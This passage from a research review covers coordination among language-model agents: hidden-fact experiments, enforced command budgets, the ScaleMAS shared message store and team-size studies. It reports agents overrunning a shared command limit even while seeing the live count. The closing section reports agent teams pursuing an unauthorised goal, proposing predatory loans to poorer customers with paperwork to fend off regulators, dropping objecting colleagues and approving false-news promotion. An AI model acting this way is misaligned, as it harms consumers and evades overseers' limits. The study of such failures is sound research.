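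Agents together often observe much more than any one of them does alone. B cannot see whether A switched to cents, but A can, so one message from A can solve the problem. In most of the split-information experiments described so far (the mazes, the simulated company, the hidden profile task and CooperBench), the agents together held everything they needed. The theorem explains why private reasoning could not supply a missing piece of information in those experiments, but not why the agents failed to exchange it.

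*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) is a benchmark that forces agents to exchange information. The operating system separates the roles of planner, executor and verifier, so that no role has permission to do all three of reading the full requirements, editing the files and certifying the result. In Heng's analysis of published TeamBench runs, removing the planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points, and removing the verifier lowered it by 11 to 12. When runs that lacked only the verifier's sign-off counted as passes, the full team passed 36.0% of tasks, and a single agent with all the information passed 31.1%. That difference may be due to chance (*p* = 0.18), and the arrangements also used different amounts of compute.

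### Hiding one event from a model

Heng tested the missing-fact case with 40 tasks and one model, GPT-6 Sol. Each task shows a log of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to a shared setting, and the model must name the revision now in force. The last event is one of three operations, each of which leaves a different revision in force. Each task has one version with this event visible and one with it blacked out. When it is blacked out, the prompt is the same whichever operation came last, so guessing among the three possible revisions should be right in about 13 of the 40 tasks.

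| What the model could use | Correct, event visible | Correct, event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40, 40, 40 | 12, 17, 14 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 | 13 |
| A majority vote over five samples | 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that returns only notes already visible | 40 | 13 |
| A tool that can read any event | 40 | 40 |
| One sentence naming the current revision | 40 | 40 |

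The best result without the missing event, 17 of 40, is consistent with chance (*p* = 0.14). Because the prompts were identical, the model could not beat chance in the long run. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the design did not leak the answer and that the model could do the task once it had the fact. It does not show whether more reasoning helps when the fact is visible, because the model already scored perfectly at low effort.

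The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the event was hidden. An agent that recognises it is guessing could ask for the missing fact instead of reasoning further.

Some models do worse than guessing. In a companion study with 80 new tasks, Heng found that Claude Opus 5.5 got 13 to 21 right and Claude Haiku 5.5 got 0 to 6. Guessing would get about 27 right. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku gave the revision in force before the hidden event, as though nothing had changed. That assumption was always wrong in these tasks, though it might often be right in ordinary work. More reasoning could have raised Haiku's score towards one third by leading it to consider the other possibilities. Both models scored 80 out of 80 when given the current revision.

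### Thinking and looking

Both query tools in the experiment let the model spend extra compute, but the only one that helped gave the model information it had not already seen. Heng proves that queries can guarantee a valid action exactly when some sequence of them divides the situations that look the same to the model into groups whose members share a valid action.

| B spends compute on | Can B learn whether A switched to cents? |
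|---|---|
| Reasoning for longer | No |
| Drawing more samples and voting | No |
| Having another agent review B's files | No |
| Asking A | Yes, if A answers correctly |
| Opening A's patch | Yes |
| Running a test on the merged program | Yes, if the test reads a price |

A few well-chosen queries can resolve ambiguity that reasoning alone cannot. Suppose eight situations look alike to an agent and each needs a different action. Without a query, the best guaranteed success rate is 1/8, however many tokens the agent spends on reasoning. Each yes-or-no query can at best halve the number of possibilities, so the best guaranteed rate rises to 1/4 after one query, 1/2 after two and 1 after three.

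Raising the reasoning effort can still help indirectly, by leading an agent to check for new information more often. When Lai and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5's effort, its pass rate rose, but it also took more actions per task. An experiment that reports only total tokens cannot separate the effect of more reasoning from that of gathering more information, so it should also count the queries that returned something new.

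An agent may also fail to check a fact because it already has an answer, even if that answer is out of date. Heng tested this on τ²-bench Telecom, a customer-service benchmark in which a customer controls the phone and an assistant controls the account. In some conversations, the software changed an account detail after the assistant had read it. An ordinary check of current policy did not stop the assistant from acting on the old figure in any of 10 conversations, because none of its actions broke a rule when it was taken. In other conversations, the software undid a change the assistant had completed, without telling the assistant. With the ordinary checks, the assistant then scored 0.07 on average. When a harness detected the reversal and sent one notice, the assistant redid the work in all 15 conversations and scored 1.00 on average.

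The assistant had the puzzle-solving ability these cases required. It could also have read the account again, as it did without prompting in two other tasks. But Heng inserted the changes, so the results do not show how often accounts change during real conversations.

The facts an agent needs can also change when the rules do. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects without a language model and, partway through, added requirements such as special approval for hazardous goods. Software that kept the original data fields and rules accepted 3,961 invalid actions. With the new rules but only the original fields, it accepted no invalid actions but blocked 2,618 valid ones, because those fields no longer distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones. A procedure that added a field whenever it found two situations the current fields failed to separate made neither mistake, at 28% of the cost of showing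 every field. In 50 projects, a purchasing freeze took effect but no field recorded it, and the procedure correctly reported that no choice of fields would be enough.

### A limit that nobody enforces

Agents can also fail when every relevant fact is available. Suppose two agents share a limit of 10 test runs and each plans to use 6. Either plan alone stays within the limit, but together they need 12. If each agent checks only its own use, both checks pass and the team breaks the limit. Heng describes such a limit as having no owner, meaning that no agent or piece of software can refuse the action that would break it.

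Heng tested this on a TeamBench task that allows the whole team 20 command runs. GPT-6 Sol played all three roles at medium reasoning effort, and each arrangement ran five times.

| Arrangement | Runs that went over 20 | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that can see the live count | 4 of 5 | Median 29 |
| Harness refuses any command after the 20th | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
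| Executor may use 14, verifier 6 | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

The harness enforced the limit by blocking between 1 and 32 further attempts per run. This did not reduce the team's progress, as its average partial score was 0.874, compared with 0.860 for the ordinary team. However, only two of its five runs passed every requirement. Runs with fixed quotas produced four full passes but skipped a check on the verifier's sign-off, so the two results are not comparable.

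Heng concludes that showing agents a number is no substitute for enforcing it. The pass-or-fail results support that conclusion, but showing the live count still reduced the median from 70 commands to 29, which removed about four fifths of the excess.

The result also does not show that reasoning could never prevent this failure. Careful agents that could see the live count would exceed the limit only if they acted at the same moment, each seeing 19 runs used and each starting another. With three agents that run one command at a time, such a race could take the total to 22 at most. The median was 29, so in most trials the agents continued after the count showed that they had passed the limit. A more careful model could have stopped, and Heng did not vary the reasoning effort here, so more reasoning might reduce this failure. The case for a harness is that it enforces the limit regardless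 of how careful the model is.

A harness can enforce a limit only if it counts the actions the limit applies to. In an earlier set of 27 runs, the guard tracked an internal ledger, but the real limit applied to shell commands. The guard made no difference, and teams issued 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20.

### Pieces that fit in pairs but not together

Agents can also agree with each neighbour and still produce records that cannot all be true. Suppose a design agent records a beam's length as 1,000 millimetres (1 metre). A fabrication agent converts this to inches by dividing by 25 instead of 25.4 and gets 40 inches. A cost agent converts 40 inches back to metres and gets 1.016. Each conversion looks plausible to the two agents involved, and the error shows only when someone compares the final length with the original.

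Checking each pair of agents is enough if the connections between agents form a chain or a star, but not if they form a loop. Heng planted 600 loop errors in artificial networks. Checks on single agents or pairs found none of them, while a method that checks each independent loop once found them all.

To see whether such errors arise when nobody plants them, Heng examined public data from programs that match terms across seven vocabularies about academic conferences. A chain of individually reasonable matches can equate two different terms in one vocabulary, such as "author" and "author of paper". This happened in 23 of 45 sets of matches from 2018 to 2024. The count may include some harmless chains, because it assumes that different names always mean different things.

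Heng then gave GPT-6 Sol 40 matching tasks known to contain a conflict of this type. A single agent that saw every candidate match left no conflicts. When separate agents each saw only one pair of vocabularies, the merged result contained a conflict in 9 of the 40 tasks. An agent that sees only one pair cannot tell that its match completes a bad chain, and more thinking would not have given it the missing evidence. A check on the whole network removed all nine conflicts by deleting 47 matches, but some of those were correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

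### The two generals and other precedents

The aliasing theorem is close to results that computer scientists have used for decades to study networks of machines. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof of the best-known one, which they credit to a 1978 paper by Jim Gray. (E. A. Akkoyunlu and two colleagues had published the argument in 1975, with gangsters in place of generals.)

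Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may be captured. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough:

1. With no messages delivered, the other general does not know of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible.
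2. Suppose *k* delivered messages are not enough, but *k* + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver must attack even if it did not arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary and *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

The two generals proof relies on the sender being unable to tell whether the messenger got through. Never attacking is safe in either case, but it achieves nothing. An agent that stops and waits whenever it is unsure has the same problem.

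Sending more messages can make failure rare, even though the generals can never be certain of coordinating. If each messenger independently has an even chance of getting through, ten messengers will all fail only about once in a thousand times. But in the hidden-event tasks, drawing a thousand more samples leaves the success rate at one third, because none of the samples depends on which event took place. A proof that coordination cannot be guaranteed therefore doesn't establish whether added compute is useful.

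Halpern and Moses also anticipate the result about agents that communicate only with each other. They define a group's distributed knowledge as what a single agent would know if it had every member's view.

Moses (2016) comes even closer to the theorem in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, with the principle that an agent that may act only when a condition holds must know that it holds before acting. Otherwise, the agent would also act in some situation that looks the same to it but where the condition is false. For example, a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money must refuse everyone when it loses contact with the bank, even customers with large balances.

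Heng acknowledges these precedents and claims as new the exact condition for choosing a valid action, along with its consequences for guessing, hints and queries. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) had already applied similar reasoning to language-model agents, in a lemma about monitors that see only who cooperated with whom. If two runs show the same pattern of cooperation but only one produced sound work, such a monitor must misjudge one of them. Heng's theorem mostly restates known results, which is a reason to trust it, since its proof takes a few lines and related results have stood for decades. For the same reason, readers can infer little about how real teams behave from the theorem alone.

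### How many real failures lack a fact?

The experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. Each budget arrangement ran only five times, and exceeding the budget in four of five runs is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%. The zero overruns under enforcement do not depend on the sample, because the software refuses the 21st command. Heng, the paper's only author, works at Tote AI and argues for a particular harness design. The companion study that repeats the hidden-event result is also Heng's, so it is not an independent replication. In the paper's favour, Heng fixed the agent experiments' designs before scoring them and reported the first budget experiment even though the guard failed.

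Heng also tested cases where the theory predicts no advantage for the new harness. In a set of aircraft-design calculations, standard engineering methods and the harness both reached a consistent design in all 86 cases, with the same amount of work. In a pipeline where source documents were reissued during the work, an ordinary version-tracking tool also did as well as the harness. The benefit therefore comes from having some software that keeps the relevant fact up to date, and many systems already have such software.

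Nobody knows what share of ordinary coordination failures come from a missing fact, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Heng built or injected most of the failures in these studies. CooperBench suggests that the share may be well below half where agents can message each other. This is because in 42% of the failed runs that Khatua and colleagues read, the main cause was that an agent didn't use what its partner had told it. Those agents had the fact and might have done better with more careful reasoning.

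Researchers could use the one-sentence condition from the hidden-event experiment to measure the share of failures caused by missing information. They could take failed runs from ordinary work, return each agent to the moment before its mistake, and add one true sentence about what the other agent had done. If the agent then acts correctly, and extra reasoning without the sentence does not help, the run probably failed because the agent lacked that fact. Xia and colleagues came close to this test when they inserted notices into coding tasks, but they had built those tasks to provoke interference.

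## Can better organisation make added compute pay?

If telling agent B one true sentence about agent A's work would make B act correctly, the two agents already had enough compute and lacked only a way to get that sentence to B. Experimenters can look for such cases by changing how a team is organised while keeping its model and token budget the same. If the failure disappears, a shortage of compute did not cause it, although a larger budget might also have removed it, for example by allowing more checks.

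Experimenters can then test whether the effect of added compute depends on how the agents are organised. Suppose that going from two agents to eight leaves the success rate at 20% under the old organisation but raises it from 30% to 55% under a new one. An experimenter who tried only the old organisation would wrongly conclude that adding agents cannot help with the task.

### A shared record instead of messages

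*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* makes this comparison with ScaleMAS, a system from researchers at Meta and Harvard. They attribute the poor results of large teams to three problems. First, each agent has more to read as the team grows. Second, useful findings become harder to pick out from the partial work, some of which is wrong. Third, a larger team is more likely to have an agent stall or crash, which can halt the others if they are waiting for its output.

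Agents in ScaleMAS have no assigned roles and never write to one another. Each attempts the whole task with its usual tools, and shares a store of messages with the others through three operations:

- *Publish* adds a message that describes a finished piece of work, its result, how the agent got it, and which earlier messages or sources it used.
- *Search* takes a description and returns at most eight matching messages.
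- *Visit* opens up to eight messages that the agent already knows by name, usually because another message cites them.

Agents cannot edit or delete messages. The software rejects any message that cites something nonexistent or does not explain what each cited item contributed.

In the pricing example, A would publish the rule that every price change must clear the cached copy. B could find the rule by searching for "updating prices", and would have at most eight messages to read even if a hundred other agents were working. But this works only if A publishes the rule in time and B searches before finishing.

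Search ranks each message by adding a score for how well its wording matches the query, where the best match scores 1, to a citation weight between 0 and 1. Each new citation moves the weight 30% of the way towards 1, and every step of the run reduces it by 2%. A message that two others cite in quick succession has a weight of about 0.51 (0.3, plus 30% of the remaining 0.7), which halves in about 34 steps if no other message cites it. If the message's wording matches the query 70% as well as the best match, its total score is 1.21, which ranks it above an uncited best match with a score of 1. A message that shares no words with the query never appears, however many others cite it.

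### What happened as the groups grew

The researchers tested ScaleMAS on four tasks:

- answering hard questions by searching a fixed collection of web documents (BrowseComp-Plus)
- proving algebra theorems in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof (FATE)
- fixing bugs in real programs (SWE-bench Verified)
- finding 20 contradictions that the researchers had planted in software documentation (Contradiction Audit).

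They compared it with four alternatives: independent agents, debate, an orchestrator with workers (AOrchestra), and a shared context that every agent reads in full (DeLM). All systems used the same task prompts, tools and limits on the number of actions.

With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, going from one agent to 16 raised ScaleMAS's score from 38.1% to 65.3% on web research, from 24.0% to 56.0% on proofs, and from 4.1% to 29.4% on contradictions. Bug fixing improved up to eight agents and then levelled off. The researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 5 on every task except bug fixing, and its results improved up to eight agents, the most they tested with that model. Its score on a harder set of contradictions rose from 10.6% to 57.5%.

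Debate did not benefit in the same way. On web research with Qwen, going from two debating agents to 16 raised token use from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. At about 20 million tokens per question, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 60.0% and 16 DeLM agents scored 26.0%. ScaleMAS's advantage was smaller with Sonnet 5. At about 3.5 million tokens, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 79.8%, eight debating agents 73.0% and four independent agents 72.0%. A stronger model may be better at handling long inputs made up of other agents' work.

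The researchers also ran groups of up to 128 Qwen agents on two of the tasks. On proofs, ScaleMAS made most of its gains by 16 agents and levelled off just below 60%. On contradictions, it improved each time the number of agents doubled and reached 50.9%, while debate and DeLM never exceeded 7%. The test did not include agents working independently, so it does not show how well 128 agents would have done without sharing anything.

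The scoring also favours large groups. On the three established benchmarks, a group succeeds if any of its agents submits a correct answer. This is reasonable for proofs, because the Lean checker can identify a valid one, but a user with eight different answers to a research question would still have to choose between them. Contradiction Audit does not penalise false reports, and it counts any report that names the altered passage, even if the report pairs it with the wrong passage. The easier version has 160 passages, so a random pair has a 1 in 80 chance of including any given altered passage, and 57 random pairs would find about half of the contradictions. ScaleMAS agents had to quote the conflicting text when they published a contradiction, so they did not guess at random, but false reports could still have contributed to the rise.

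### Which part of the design helped?

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. In the table, four Qwen agents work with the full system, with a private store where each agent can read only its own messages, or with no store.

| Four agents with | Web research | Proofs | Bug fixing | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 55.1% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
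| Private store | 46.8% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| No store | 38.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 8.1% |

Reading one another's messages accounts for about half of the gain on web research and more than half on the other tasks, although the four-point difference on proofs could be due to chance. The rest comes from keeping notes, which has nothing to do with coordination. On every task except bug fixing, the harness regularly compresses an agent's history into a short summary, so a private store also serves as a memory. A single ScaleMAS agent scored 38.1% on web research, about the same as four independent agents without a store.

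In the ablations, removing the citation weight lowered scores more than removing any other part of the shared store. Without it, eight agents' scores fell from 60.0% to 40.8% on web research, from 23.1% to 9.7% on contradictions, and from 49.0% to 42.0% on proofs. Ranking messages by wording alone did no better than showing matching messages in random order. On web research, the eight agents without the citation weight also did worse than four agents who could read only their own notes, despite having twice as many chances to answer correctly. A shared store can be worse than none if agents can't tell which messages are worth reading.

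Citations seem to be a reasonable guide to quality. Messages that named a document containing real evidence received about twice as many citations from other agents as messages that named other documents. In one run, two candidate answers entered the store one step apart. Agents cited only the correct one, later searches ranked it first, and all eight agents eventually gave it. In groups of two and four, every agent gave the wrong answer. The same process could spread an error if several agents cited it early.

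### Better coordination or just more search?

Most of the gain seems to come from more efficient search. With Sonnet 5, a single agent used its web tools 134 times per question, while each agent in a group of eight used them 80 times, because the agents could build on pages others had already read. Independent agents repeat one another's searches, which is one reason eight of them needed 28.3 million tokens to fix as many bugs as four ScaleMAS agents did with 15.3 million.

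With two agents, 9% of correct research answers drew on a key document that the answering agent had never opened, and with eight agents the share rose to 24%. These answers combine what different agents know. The other correct answers may also have benefited from sharing, for instance when one agent ruled out a false lead.

Contradiction Audit comes closest to measuring coordination, because different agents may read the two halves of a contradiction. In one run, an agent noted at step 2 that an installer had shrunk from 960 MB to 400 MB. More than 200 steps later, another agent read that it had shrunk to 720 MB, found the first note by searching the store, and reported the conflict. But performance also depends on how many passages the agents read. The harder version has 320 passages, and a single Sonnet agent made only 131 calls to read or search them, so it left most of them unopened.

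None of the tasks required separate pieces of work to fit together. Even in bug fixing, each agent worked on its own copy of the program and submitted its own patch, and nobody merged the patches. ScaleMAS shows that organisation can determine whether extra agents justify the compute they use, but it has not been tried on a failure like the one in the pricing service.

ScaleMAS largely solved the problem of lost agents. With seven working agents and one that failed at every step, it scored 19.4% on contradictions, the same as with the seven working agents alone, whereas DeLM fell below 1% when one of its agents failed. In another test, agents randomly missed steps. AOrchestra lost more than half its score when agents missed one step in five, because every result had to pass through the orchestrator. Eight ScaleMAS agents that missed four steps in five still proved 22.0% of the theorems. Together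 they did about as much work as one or two uninterrupted agents, and a single uninterrupted agent proved 24.0%, so the interruptions wasted little of their work.

### Eight agents on a web development team

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the most efficient size for a software team. Their title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding people to a late software project can make it later. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system, and kept the model, roles and instructions the same. For each team size, they divided the total tokens by the number of agents.

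This average was lowest at or near eight agents for seven applications and at six for the other. Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. In small teams, each added agent lowers the average because the agents share the work. Around eight agents, the savings and the added overhead roughly balance. In larger teams, the average rises, which the researchers attribute to growing coordination overhead.

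Tokens per agent is not a failure rate, and a simple model shows how such a curve can arise whether or not the software works. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens of planning however many agents there are, and each agent also spends 1,000 tokens on each colleague. With *n* agents, the average is

*64,000/n + 1,000(n − 1)*.

| Agents | Tokens per agent | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
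| 4 | 19,000 | 76,000 |
| 8 | 15,000 | 120,000 |
| 16 | 19,000 | 304,000 |
| 32 | 33,000 | 1,056,000 |

The average is lowest at eight agents, but the total never falls. The total also kept rising with team size in the real experiment, so a customer who wanted one online shop would have paid least for a single agent. Eight agents would be the better choice only if they finished sooner or produced a better shop, and the token counts don't measure speed or quality.

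Wu and colleagues then designed a team of specialists that communicate mostly through a coordinator. If every agent can write to every other, eight agents form 28 pairs and 32 agents form 496. With one agent as coordinator, a team of eight has only 7 main links and a team of 32 has 31.

On five applications, this team implemented 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, but it used four times as many tokens and nearly six times as long. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the extra compute. A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes closer to matching compute. The team completed 85.7% and Claude Code 82.0%, with the same number of model calls and about 2% more tokens for the team, which also took a third longer. (One of the token counts is implausible, since it implies that Claude Code wrote more than 1,000 lines of code with 1,174 tokens.)

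The difference of 3.7 points is inconclusive because results vary far more than that between sets of runs. The same team completed 78% of the equipment-borrowing application in one comparison and 100% in the other. Wu and colleagues also did not test the new design at different team sizes, so they have not shown that it makes larger teams worthwhile.

### Matching the fix to the failure

Other experiments changed one rule or mechanism at a time. The table lists the failure that each change addresses and the clearest reported effect.

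| Fix | Failure it addresses | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit protocol (Yadav and colleagues) | Agents do not follow a clear procedure for asking, sending and submitting | GPT-5-mini completed 99% more tasks |
| Payment for sharing (Yadav and colleagues) | Agents withhold information | o3 completed 191% more tasks |
| Shared principles (Hayler and colleagues) | Agents assume a convention that their partner does not share | Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in 6 of 9 games, GPT-5.2 in 5 of 9 |
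| Enforced limit, as tested by Heng | Each agent stays within its own plan but the team exceeds a joint limit | Prevented every overrun in the 20-command test described in the previous section |
| Central checking (Kim and colleagues) | One agent's error passes into the result unchecked | 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, against 4.6% more for independent agents |

Only central checking needs much extra compute. A fix does little for a team without the failure it addresses. Payment for sharing, for example, barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's output because its agents were already answering requests.

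If a team uses central checking, the placement of the stronger model matters. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, teams with strong workers and a weaker orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse.

Developers can also use compute to find a better rule before the agents start work. Hayler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to generate and revise shared principles, and kept those that helped separately written programs work together in two games. The resulting rule is to prefer actions that would still make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. It is about a third as long as the researchers' handwritten principles, and it worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast. When other models wrote programs with it, only pairs of different models improved, and the gain was modest. Developers need to do such a search only once, and every later run can use the result.

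### Better coordination is not better conduct

A team can coordinate well on something it should not be doing. Hundreds of agents in a test worked together on a goal nobody had authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Ordinary business tasks can produce a milder version of the problem. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical concern. Ten tasks required a consulting proposal and drew on enforcement cases by US federal agencies. The other two required software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views, and the other had to decide which hospital patients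 to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

The consulting teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. A model graded each proposal for business value and for adherence to the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software tasks, the researchers could instead count views, false stories, costs and missed cases of sepsis.

One client was a bank that wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and had noticed that poorer customers paid more in fees. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. Its proposal scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of agents proposed to find customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and sell them loans designed for repeated refinancing. Some of the agents had raised ethical concerns, and the team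 responded by adding paperwork to defend the plan against regulators. The team's final proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

On the consulting tasks, single Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams, on a scale from 1 to 7. The single agents also refused more often, and refusals score high on ethics, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also gave those by single agents higher ratings, 0.72 compared with 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

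Judging by the transcripts, dividing the work seems to have been partly responsible. An agent assigned only to project revenue or search the web seldom considered who might be harmed, whereas a single agent saw the whole plan. Agents also stopped emailing colleagues who objected, which kept the project moving but left the objections out of the final proposal. On the news task, one agent wrote a strategy that promoted false stories, and a second agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced one itself. This is a coordination failure as defined here, because some agents recognised the harm but the team's output did not reflect it. The same runs would count as good coordination if the measure were business success.

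The gap depends on the model. The table shows how far teams scored above or below single agents, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |

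With the newer model, the ethics gap and the team's business advantage both almost disappeared on consulting and sepsis treatment but remained on the news task. None of the three settings produced a team that was clearly more effective than a single agent and just as ethical. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send their emails in the right format.

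On the software tasks with Opus 4.1, teams of two, four and eight agents all scored higher than a single agent on the business goal but lower on ethics, at roughly 0.75 to 0.85 compared with 0.95. The researchers gave the single agent more iterations to allow for its larger job, but this does not equalise tokens, so extra compute may explain part of both differences. They also chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so the results do not show how often teams behave worse in ordinary work.
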